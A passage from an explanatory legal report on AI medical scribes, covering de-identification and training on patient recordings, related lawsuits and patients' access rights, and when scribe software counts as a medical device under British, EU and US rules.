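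- **Expert Determination.** Someone with suitable statistical expertise concludes that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

Safe Harbor works best on a spreadsheet, where software can delete the column of names, but the identifying details in a conversation aren't sorted into columns. A patient might say, "I came out in a rash the week after the ferry sank, and my sister, who runs the only bakery on the island, drove me in." A program that searches for names, numbers and calendar dates might remove nothing, yet many of the patient's neighbours would know who was speaking.

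HHS gives the example of a record that identifies the patient by listing their occupation as former president of a state university. Cook, a data privacy consultant, points out that doctors' notes could easily contain such details and that software for removing obvious names will miss them. The organisation must remove the listed identifiers wherever they appear. For other details in free text, the test in HHS's guidance, according to Mondaq, is whether the organisation actually knows that they reveal the patient's identity. That test is rather lenient for a company that processes millions of conversations and reads almost none of them. An expert would have to consider whether a recipient could work out who the patient is, even if the vendor doesn't know that this is possible.

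Voice recordings are even harder to de-identify. Software can use a recording to make a voice print, a set of measurements that identifies the speaker, so a vendor that keeps the original audio would struggle to satisfy Safe Harbor. Atiku reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner has warned that it may be "virtually impossible" to de-identify voice recordings. HIPAA's *limited data set*, which may keep dates and towns when used for research, public health or health care operations, must also exclude voice prints. A carefully cleaned transcript is the most defensible training material, and a vendor that says it trains on "de-identified audio" should be able to show the hospital an expert's report.

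Even when de-identification is lawful, it leaves the hospital with little control. If a model is trained on audio on day 20, deleting the audio after 30 days doesn't remove what the model learned. Goodman and Morgan find it ironic that hospitals destroy transcripts that could reveal errors while AI companies keep de-identified copies to build products. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* suggests that an AI company's right to train models on recordings may also help patients meet the capability test in California wiretap suits.

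### The complaint against Dayton Children's Hospital

In November 2026, a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio. According to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026), her complaint alleges that the hospital used Abridge's scribe to record her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, and that nobody told the family the tool was "listening, capturing, and preserving every word".

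According to Van Alstin, the complaint also alleges that the two children's care included mental health services and that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products. It says families' most private disclosures became "raw materials" for AI. It also alleges that the hospital failed to get proper consent to share the recordings and, in some cases, did not disclose that they would be used for training. The mother wants damages and an order stopping the hospital from using the tool.

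The hospital "strongly" disputes the allegations and describes the technology it uses as secure and HIPAA-compliant. Dayton Children's publicly announced its partnership with Abridge and called itself one of the first children's hospitals in the country to adopt the product. It is less clear how widely staff used it. According to the complaint, the product was in all the hospital's clinics by May 2025, but a local news report from about that time said roughly 25% of providers used it.

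No court appears to have certified a class in the case by early December 2026. Van Alstin writes that the case has been awarded class-action status, but this is very probably a mistake, as WHIO reports only the filing. A plaintiff can propose a class when filing a complaint, but only a judge can certify one, usually after both sides have argued about whether the patients' claims are similar enough.

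The hospital's defence and some of the mother's allegations could both be true. If the BAA allowed Abridge to de-identify recordings and Abridge did so properly, HIPAA would not require the parents' permission for training, and the mother would need to rely on another law. Ohio's Supreme Court held in *Biddle v. Warren General Hospital* (1999) that patients can sue a hospital for disclosing their medical information without authorisation or a legal privilege. The hospital in that case had given patient forms to its law firm, which looked through them for patients who might qualify for benefits that would pay their bills. A court might see a scribe vendor differently, since the vendor needs the conversation to write the note. The mother's case would be stronger if she could show that Abridge trained on recordings that still identified her children.

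### Training on recordings under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation* (Article 5(1)(b)), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Building a better commercial product is a different purpose from writing up a patient's sore throat. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible, including its link to the original one, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the person. The sensitivity of health data and the patient's expectation that the recording would be used only for a note both count against the vendor. *Beyond human ears* similarly points out that people who describe their symptoms to get treatment may not anticipate that a company will use those descriptions to develop algorithms.

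The vendor is the controller for its own training and might rely on legitimate interests under Article 6 of the GDPR, but it would also need an exception under Article 9. The health care exception fits patient care much better than product development, so the vendor is mostly left with explicit consent or a national law on research. In Britain, the duty of confidentiality is another obstacle, because the implied consent that covers a patient's own care does not extend to training a commercial model.

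Vendors can try to avoid these rules by anonymising the data, but the GDPR's standard for anonymisation is higher than HIPAA's for de-identification. Data are *anonymous* when neither the controller nor anyone else can identify a person from them by means they are reasonably likely to use. *Pseudonymised* data have had names and other direct identifiers replaced, but someone with separately kept information, such as a key, can still link them to a person. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code for re-identifying de-identified records, but under the GDPR those records would still be personal data for a hospital that holds the code.

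Pseudonymised data need not be personal data for everyone, as the CJEU confirmed on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The case fell under the data protection law for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

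The CJEU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters, their comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. However, the SRB knew who the commenters were when it collected the comments, so its duty to tell them about recipients had to be judged from its own position at that time.

A hospital that removes names from transcripts before sending them to an AI developer must therefore still tell patients about the developer. The developer might be in Deloitte's position if it receives only these transcripts and has no key for re-identifying patients. A scribe vendor usually isn't, because it has already received the patient's voice and often their name in the appointment list. To benefit from the ruling, the vendor would have to remove every reasonable means of linking its training data to the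 original recordings.

The model may also contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, its developer must show that the likelihood of someone extracting training data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, deliberately or by accident. A scribe that reproduced one patient's details in another patient's note would clearly fail this test. Regulators should assess anonymity case by case.

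Under the opinion, a hospital or other organisation that uses a model someone else trained should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law in training it. If the model really is anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make later use of it unlawful. But the opinion expressly leaves out the special rules on health data and the compatibility of purposes, which are the two hardest questions for recordings of consultations.

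### *Raphael v. Mantei*

Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that an AI scribe recorded Gail Renee Raphael's last visit with her primary care doctor in March 2026. According to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the visit was a video appointment with a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. Raphael and the doctor discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist to treat Raphael, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. The clinic's scribe, Microsoft's DAX, had recorded the conversation to draft a summary for the doctor to edit.

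Raphael wanted the recording and asked the Clark County Superior Court for a preliminary injunction, a court order made before a full trial. Washington's health care information act gives patients access to their recorded health care information within 15 working days of a written request. A provider may refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information was compiled, and is used, solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or "administrative purposes". The clinic relied on the last of these.

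The Litigation Center of the American Medical Association and State Medical Societies supported the clinic in a joint brief with Washington's medical and hospital associations. They argued that a scribe updates an old process, since doctors have always used dictation and handwritten notes to prepare the record. They said only the final note contains the physician's professional judgement and is used to provide care. In their view, giving patients the recording would extend the act to a new kind of temporary, preliminary material.

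On 7 August 2026 the court ruled for the clinic. It gave "administrative purpose" its ordinary meaning, "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that helping physicians prepare a written record was such a purpose, so the recording was exempt.

The reasoning is open to challenge. A clinic also makes the final note partly for internal use, so the court's definition would cover far too much unless a judge can clearly separate the recording from the care. The comparison with handwritten notes is also imperfect, because a doctor writes down only what seems worth noting, whereas the recording contains everything the patient said. The associations want to keep the recording out of the record because it lacks professional judgement, but a patient who disputes the note would want it for that same reason.

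The ruling is also much narrower than the headline of Henry's article, which the American Medical Association published after supporting the winning side. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, even in Washington, and this one interprets an exception in a single state's law. Because the exception includes the word "solely", it should no longer apply if a doctor replays a recording to check what dose the patient is taking before writing a prescription, since the clinic is then using the recording for care.

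### The same request under HIPAA and the GDPR

HIPAA gives patients access to information in their *designated record set*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this includes a provider's medical and billing records and any records used "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals. Records kept for administrative purposes are not generally exempt. Records that the vendor maintains for the hospital can also be part of the set.

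Whether the recording belongs to the designated record set therefore depends largely on how clinicians use it. If software turns the recording into a draft note and nobody opens the recording again, the hospital can argue that clinicians based their decisions on the note. The patient could reply that the recording was still used "in part", because the note came from it. In McDermott's view, patients have no right to mere drafts, but a recording or transcript may belong to the set, depending on context, timing and working habits. The firm warns that a busy doctor who knows there is a recording may put off finishing the note. If a colleague uses the transcript to treat the patient in the meantime, the hospital will find it hard to argue that the transcript is only a draft.

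*Raphael* does not answer this federal question. A state exception cannot take away access that HIPAA guarantees, although patients cannot sue to enforce it.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a broader right of access. It covers personal data whether or not they belong to the official record, and that includes a recording of a patient discussing their illness. In *FT v DW* (2023), the CJEU held that a dental patient was entitled to a free first copy of the data in his records without giving a reason, even though he wanted it for a possible claim against the dentist. The hospital must protect other people's rights, so it might have to remove what a relative said about their own health, but this would rarely justify withholding the whole recording.

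| | Washington's act in *Raphael* | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Recorded health care information | The designated record set | Personal data about the patient |
| Main argument against giving the recording | It serves solely administrative purposes | Nobody used it to make decisions about the patient | Disclosure would harm another person's rights |
| Time to respond | 15 working days | 30 days, or 15 under the new rule from July 2027, plus 30 | One month, plus two |

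A patient like Raphael in Dublin or Leeds would therefore probably get the recording if it still existed when the request arrived. If the vendor had already deleted it on schedule, there would be nothing to copy. But once a patient has requested information they are entitled to, erasing it to avoid handing it over is a criminal offence in the UK.

### When the patient sues for malpractice

A patient with no right to the recording under access laws may still get it in a lawsuit. In American *discovery*, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other unless a privilege protects it, even if the evidence isn't part of the official medical record. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that lawyers or investigators could request audio and transcripts even where policies don't treat them as part of the chart. The medical associations in *Raphael* also wanted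 protection from discovery, but the court decided only whether the records act required disclosure.

In the penicillin case, the audio could help either side. If the patient mentions the allergy on the recording, the doctor will struggle to defend the signed note. If the patient never mentioned it, the recording could clear the doctor of ignoring the warning, though not necessarily of failing to ask about allergies. Comparing the audio with the transcript would also show which part of the software failed, and the hospital would need to know that before trying to recover money from its vendor. Without the audio or the transcript, the case may depend on what the doctor and patient remember of a short conversation.

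Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends keeping reviewed clinical content in the medical record, drafts under a separate retention policy, and system logs in technical files. Separating them makes the chart easier to read, but a court could still order the other files to be produced. Goodman and Morgan suggest that transcripts used strictly for quality improvement may already be protected from discovery. They think identifiable transcripts kept for wider research might need new laws, such as a period during which malpractice lawyers could not demand them.

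A lawyer and physician interviewed by Healthcare Dive knew of no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, but cautioned that such suits take a long time to emerge. A hospital can generally delete recordings under a consistent policy until it has reason to expect a claim. It must then preserve relevant evidence, including recordings it can obtain from the vendor. If a federal judge finds that a party destroyed electronic evidence to deprive the other side of it, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. When a patient reports a serious reaction to penicillin, the hospital's lawyers may have only days to stop an automatic deletion, so the vendor contract should let them do so for a single file.

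## When does a documentation tool become a medical device?

The scribe in the penicillin case is not a medical device in Britain and probably isn't one in the United States, even though its mistake could seriously injure someone. Device law in Britain, the United States and the EU starts from what the manufacturer says a product is for. The scribe can therefore become a device if the vendor adds suggested diagnoses, or merely advertises it as a guide to diagnosis.

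### Intended purpose

Software is a medical device if its *intended purpose* is medical, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), judges that purpose from everything the manufacturer claims, including on websites and in sales presentations, according to its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The EU uses nearly the same test, and American law uses a similar concept, "intended use".

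A product is not a medical device merely because doctors use it. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces a medical textbook on screen. A doctor may use it to help diagnose a patient, but the software's purpose is only to display the text. A product's technology does not determine whether it is a device either, so a scribe is not a device merely because it is built on a large language model.

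One product can do several jobs, so each function has to be assessed separately. The table lists the usual functions from the simplest to the most advanced and applies the British rules to each.

| Function | What it might produce in the penicillin consultation | Device in Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The patient's words about the allergy | No |
| Summary | A line in the draft note recording the allergy | No |
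| Structured data | An entry for the allergy list, which the doctor confirms | No |
| Suggested codes | The standard code for penicillin allergy | No, if someone named the allergy aloud |
| Missing-data check | A reminder that the note does not describe the reaction | No |
| Suggested diagnosis | "Consider bacterial tonsillitis" | Yes |
| Automatic orders | A throat swab that the software chooses and orders itself | Yes |

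### The nine British examples

The MHRA published its guidance on 29 July 2026 and illustrated it with nine imaginary products, five of which are not medical devices. Example 1 is a scribe that only transcribes. Example 2 also summarises. Example 3 sorts information from the visit into problem lists, medication lists or order forms, and may remind the clinician of data that seem missing. Example 4 suggests clinical codes, but only for conditions that someone mentioned explicitly. Example 5 drafts discharge summaries and letters, and may draw on the patient's existing record.

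In all five, a clinician reviews the output and the manufacturer does not intend the product to add clinical information or advice of its own. The MHRA treats writing up a consultation as an administrative task, even if the notes help in treating the patient. A tool that only summarises is therefore outside device law for the same reason a dictation machine is.

The false line "no known allergies" adds something nobody said, but the vendor never intended it. In the MHRA's view, hallucinations and misuse don't in themselves give a product a new purpose. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from them.

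The other four examples are devices. Example 7 works exactly like the summariser in Example 2, but it is a device solely because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The claim matters because a doctor who believes it may rely on the summary in a way that the maker of Example 2 never invited. The rule also stops vendors from selling a product on its medical benefits while avoiding the duties that come with them.

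Example 6 is a summariser with an optional button for "generated insights", which include possible diagnoses and treatments. The manufacturer says that the product offers no clinical suggestions, and an on-screen warning says that the insights do not replace traditional diagnosis. Neither statement stops the product from being a medical device, because the software provides the feature and the sales material promotes it. The MHRA does not accept a general disclaimer if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. It also ranks warnings last among ways to reduce risk, after safer design and other protective measures. Microsoft's statement that its products are not medical devices would therefore not decide the status of Dragon Copilot in Britain. The MHRA would look at what each function does and how Microsoft promotes it.

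In Example 9, the software drafts a report from dictation and test results, then recommends diagnoses with little or no explanation. In Example 8, an AI agent saves its transcript to the record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them.

Example 8 both saves notes without review and places orders, so it doesn't settle whether a scribe that saves unreviewed notes but orders nothing is a device. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, thinks it probably would be, since it is hard to describe software as merely assisting with paperwork when no human checks the result. That seems right, although the MHRA has not confirmed it. If a doctor signs Example 2's drafts unread, the result is much the same, but Example 2 remains outside the rules because its manufacturer intended a review.

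Drafting an order can also be either documentation or a clinical suggestion. If the doctor says "let's get a chest X-ray" and the software fills in the form for the doctor to confirm, the software resembles Example 3. If it drafts an X-ray order based on the conversation when the doctor hasn't asked for one, it is making a clinical suggestion.

### Class I and Class IIa

A medical device's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. In Britain, the manufacturer of a Class I device itself declares that the device complies and registers it with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called an approved body must certify the device.

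British law still uses the classification rules of an older EU directive. The MHRA considers two of them most relevant to scribes. Rule 10 generally puts software that allows "direct diagnosis" in Class IIa, and Rule 12 puts devices that no other rule covers in Class I. Software allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for the diagnosis, or if the manufacturer claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks.

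The MHRA gives the example of a tool that analyses a consultation to estimate the probability of a disease, where clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment. That tool belongs in Class IIa. The third part of the definition could also cover Example 7, since guiding diagnosis sounds like supporting a diagnostic task. If so, adding one sentence to its marketing would mean that a summariser previously exempt from device regulation needed outside certification.

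### How NHS England's position changed

For more than a year, NHS buyers had a different understanding. Bristows traces the confusion to ambiguous MHRA guidance on digital mental health products, published in February 2025. NHS England then said in its own guidance on scribes that tools using generative AI to summarise consultations needed at least Class I status. Bristows reads that guidance as treating practically all scribes as devices.

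The MHRA's July 2026 guidance reversed this for products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. On the same day, the heads of technology at NHS England and of the MHRA explained the change in a joint letter to the health service, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). NHS England also removed its explanation of device law from its own guidance. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told HTN that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which products counted as medical devices (*MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*).

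A survey suggests that few vendors met NHS England's Class I requirement while it still applied, or at least that few said so. For *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers searched websites, NHS procurement portals and the MHRA's public register between 1 and 15 November 2025. They found 118 products marketed as healthcare AI scribes. Vendors explicitly claimed Class I status for only nine, and the researchers found only six of those on the register under the same company or a clearly linked one. Vendors made data protection claims for 88 products but rarely published evidence such as a DPIA.

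These figures don't show that more than a hundred vendors were breaking the law. The researchers found clear evidence of British or NHS availability for only 46 products, and British users could not access 15 of the others. (The availability categories add up to 121 products, so these counts are slightly off.) Many of the vendors that claimed no device status may have been right under the 2026 guidance. The three that claimed a status the researchers could not verify are more worrying, because a GP who saw the claim would probably have assumed that somebody had checked it.

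In their letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask NHS trust boards to understand what their products can do, especially beyond transcription and summarising, and to review any change that might alter a product's status. They also want contracts that let the trust manage such changes, including when the vendor updates its AI model. They expect AI scribes to move towards ordering medicines and tests, so a product that medical device rules did not cover when the hospital bought it may be covered later.

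### What American law excludes

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the US definition of a medical device by adding section 520(o)(1) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section excludes five kinds of software function, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces in its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). Three of the exclusions matter most for documentation tools.

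Paragraph (A) excludes administrative support of a health care facility, including billing, claims and appointment schedules. This exclusion fits a tool that suggests billing codes. The list does not include clinical notes, but it is not exhaustive.

Paragraph (C) excludes software that serves as an electronic patient record by storing, transferring, displaying or converting the equivalent of a paper chart. Health professionals must have created or reviewed the records, the software must be part of a certified record system, and it must not be intended to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. A separate scribe app may lack the certification. But the FDA said in *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) that it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that fails only the certification condition.

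A scribe fits paragraph (C) imperfectly, since choosing what to keep from a conversation is more than converting its format. The FDA's closest example of software that is not a device is an app that records a consultation and sends the recording to the patient. But a vendor doesn't need an exclusion if its product doesn't meet the basic definition of a device, and the vendor of a tool that only writes down what people said has a good argument that the tool has no diagnostic or treatment purpose.

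Paragraph (E) covers *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps a professional decide what to do. It matters when a scribe starts making suggestions. The software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
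- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A scribe can use a microphone to transcribe speech and still meet the first condition. But under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is a device if it analyses the sound of a cough, or of someone reciting sentences, to diagnose bronchitis. A scribe that analysed a patient's voice for signs of illness would probably be a device too.

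The third condition requires the user to be a professional. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. A scribe can therefore draft an after-visit letter containing the doctor's advice, but the vendor would take a risk if the software added advice the doctor hadn't given and sent the letter before the doctor read it.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends telling the professional what data the software used, how the developers built and tested it, and what data were missing for this patient. One of its examples is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The software is a device because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or provide the full reports. A scribe that suggests "consider depression" without giving reasons would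 fail the condition too. The FDA also thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent recommendations, so an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device.

### The FDA's changes in 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 decision support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. Neither version names AI scribes, but the new guidance makes it easier to add suggestions to them.

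Under the FDA's old approach, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list was more likely to be treated as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. This is called *enforcement discretion*. The product may still legally be a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without an act of Congress.

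One of the new examples closely resembles a documentation tool. The software drafts a summary for the report from a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist reviews and finalises it. The FDA would not enforce device requirements for this product. In Britain it would probably be a device, because the MHRA classes the software in its Example 9 as one, and that software also drafts a report and suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review.

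The FDA does not extend its leniency to software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. That could rule out leniency for a general language model that relies on what it learned in training. A vendor would have a stronger case if its tool matched the radiologist's findings to a named guideline and showed the match.

Lawyers differ somewhat on how far the FDA has moved. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer stance on single recommendations within an otherwise similar approach. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes a broader reading of the exclusion and calls it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. On either reading, the FDA will tolerate more suggestions from an AI scribe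 than it did in 2025, so the practical effect for vendors is similar.

The FDA has also begun to consider separate rules for generative AI. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, which changes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA proposes to rate the risk of each function partly by how independently it acts, from giving information up to fully autonomous action. A summariser would be near the bottom of that scale and a scribe that orders tests near the top. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part approach but asks the FDA not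 to extend it to software outside the statutory definition of a device, which would leave most scribes unaffected.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. General-purpose software is not a device merely because a hospital uses it.

The leading case is *Snitem*, which the CJEU decided in December 2017 under the older directive. Philips sold software that helped intensive care doctors prescribe drugs. France required a national certificate for prescribing software, but Philips and Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology, argued that products already carrying the European device marking did not need one. The court held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it does not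 act on the body. This does not cover software that only stores, collects or transmits data. If a product has both kinds of function, only the medical ones need to meet the device rules.

MDCG 2019-11, guidance from the EU's national device authorities revised in June 2025, builds on this case. Under the guidance, whether software is a medical device depends on whether it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. A scribe does much more than store the conversation, and it works on one patient's data at a time. Its status therefore depends on whether writing a clinical note is a medical purpose, a question the MHRA answered for Britain.

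The EU has not yet officially said when a documentation tool becomes a medical device. Bristows reports long-standing rumours that the EU committee for borderline products is considering a scribe referred by Norway's regulator, and hopes the MHRA's new guidance will prompt a decision. A vendor in Belfast faces the same uncertainty, because that guidance covers only Great Britain and Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

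Being classed as a device has greater consequences in the EU because of Rule 11 of the regulation, which puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa. The software moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is in Class I. Rule 11 applies only to software that is already a device, so it doesn't turn a summariser into one. But if the authorities decided that a summariser was a device, its vendor would struggle to keep it in Class I, since doctors use notes when they decide on treatment. NHS England's old compromise of treating summarisers as Class I devices might therefore not be available in the EU.

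In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including a rewrite of Rule 11 that would let more software into the lower risk classes. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the change becomes law. Until then, vendors should plan around the current rule.

### Where note checkers fall

Note checkers are near the middle of the scale, and a small change in what they report can change whether they count as medical devices. The table compares four messages a checker might show a doctor before the note is signed. The first British answer follows the MHRA's Example 3, and the other entries are inferences from the rules above.

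| Message | Britain | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amoxicillin has no dose." | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "The transcript mentions a penicillin allergy, but the note says there are none." | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "This patient is allergic to penicillin. Avoid amoxicillin." | Probably a device | Device | Not a device if it meets the four conditions |
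| "Thirst and weight loss: consider diabetes." | Device | Device, at least Class IIa | Not a device, or tolerated, if it meets the conditions |

The first two messages point out a blank or a mismatch in the paperwork, which the doctor can correct without medical advice from the tool. The last two use the patient's information to say something about treatment or disease. The allergy warning closely resembles the function in *Snitem*, whose reasoning still matters in Britain because British law is based on the older directive at issue in that case. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug and allergy warnings among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a device.

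A vendor probably could not keep its checker outside the British rules by having it report that the note records thirst and weight loss but no blood sugar result. If the checker prompts for a blood sugar result only when the symptoms suggest diabetes, it applies medical knowledge to the patient, and a reasonable doctor would take the message as a hint. A checker that prompts for the same list of items in every note is much more likely to stay outside the rules.

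### What a vendor must do if its product is a device

A device manufacturer in Britain or the EU must manage risks systematically, keep technical documentation and evaluate the clinical evidence for its product. Manufacturers of Class I software usually do this without outside approval. For Class IIa and above, an approved body in Britain or a notified body in the EU examines the manufacturer's work before the product goes on sale. Device status can also bring a product under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the next section covers.

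The United States sorts medical devices into Class I, II or III by risk. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?* explains that Class I devices are subject to general controls such as the ban on misbranding, Class II devices can face additional controls, and Class III devices need FDA approval before sale. The FDA has little experience applying these rules to language models. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

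Incident reporting may matter more to patients than the certificate. EU manufacturers normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, and Britain has had similar rules since June 2025. The federal statute published by govinfo requires American hospitals to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that a device may have contributed to a patient's death. They must also report serious injuries to the manufacturer.

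None of this applies to the scribe in the penicillin case. Even if the patient died, no device law would require the hospital or the vendor to report the false line to a regulator. The hospital might investigate and warn its own doctors, but another hospital using the same scribe, perhaps with the same stock phrase in its template, might hear nothing. Before the vendor sold the software, nobody would have to show that it recorded allergies correctly, nor would anyone have to test it again after the vendor replaced the language model.

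Other rules partly cover scribes that aren't medical devices. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to the hospital whether or not the scribe is a device. NHS suppliers must also follow DCB0129, a standard for managing the clinical risks of health software. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no power over software that isn't a device, so the MHRA's advice about designing out hallucinations may not bind the vendor of a pure scribe. The firm suggests two ways the advice could still matter. The MHRA might treat a failure to restrict what the software can do as an implied medical claim, which would make the product a device, or the failure might breach DCB0129 and lead the vendor to lose its NHS customers. American law has no direct equivalent of DCB0129 for scribes.

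### Is the line in the right place?

Critics mainly argue that a clinical note affects treatment even if its author intended only to keep a record. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, spoke to Medical Economics (2025) about a paper in which he and his colleagues argue that patients and clinicians are left unprotected because scribes escape FDA regulation, even as more decisions rely on notes written by AI. Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*, from the University of Melbourne, describes a scribe that recorded an entire neurological examination that never took place. The next doctor would read that passage as evidence that the patient's nerves were normal.

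The FDA wants doctors to be able to see the basis for a recommended treatment because people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. They can also trust a fluent summary too readily, but no device rule requires the vendor to show which words in the transcript support each line. In Dublin, a warning that stops a doctor from prescribing penicillin to an allergic patient is a medical device. That warning depends on the allergy list, where the entry "no known allergies" may have been drafted by an AI scribe that isn't regulated as a device.

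Defenders of the current boundary can reply that a summary is easier for doctors to check than a diagnosis, because they heard what the patient said, whereas a suggested diagnosis may draw on knowledge they lack. Doctors have relied for decades on typists and on dictation software that was not certified as a medical device, and both make mistakes. Regulation can also delay adoption, and Bristows blames the uncertainty of 2025 for holding up AI in the NHS. NHS England presents the new guidance as the clear, risk-proportionate approach that a national commission had recommended.

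The FDA's evidence gives the defenders only modest support. In its 2024 report, the agency found more benefits than risks to patients from the software functions that Congress had excluded. But those functions range from billing systems to fitness apps, and the agency's review of literature and incident reports ended in July 2024, before many hospitals had adopted AI scribes. Because nobody has to report errors in non-device software as device incidents, a low number of reports would be weak evidence that the software is safe.

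The argument that the doctor was in the room, and so can catch errors, works well for a scribe but less well for the discharge summary tool in the MHRA's Example 5. A doctor who signs a discharge summary after a two-week stay may have met the patient only that morning, and would have to check the draft by reading much of the record that the software was supposed to save them from reading. The MHRA treats both products as administrative, but a missing allergy is harder to notice in a discharge summary than in a scribe's note.

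Vendors may not follow the legal distinction between documentation tools and medical devices, even if it is drawn in the right place. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that met its definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered their product, and they relied on disclaimers instead. The sample is small and Australian law has its own definitions, but the finding fits what NHS England says about scribes gaining new functions.

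Moving every summariser into Class I, as NHS England wanted in 2025, would not have solved this, because vendors would have assessed their own products and the November survey suggests that many would not even have registered. But it would have created a duty to report serious incidents. Regulators could require those reports for scribes and record summarisers without requiring certification. This would cost vendors fairly little and give both sides better evidence about how often wrong notes hurt people.

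## What do laws written for AI add?

Laws written for AI would do little to prevent the error in the penicillin case. The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties only to tools that do more than a plain scribe, and the American rules mostly cover what vendors tell hospitals or what hospitals tell patients. None of these laws makes anyone answerable to the patient for the false line about allergies. They matter more for tools that do more than write up a visit, and for hospitals that use an ordinary scribe in that way. Britain has no general AI statute, but a British vendor that sells to a hospital in Dublin has to follow the EU AI Act.

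### High-risk systems in the EU

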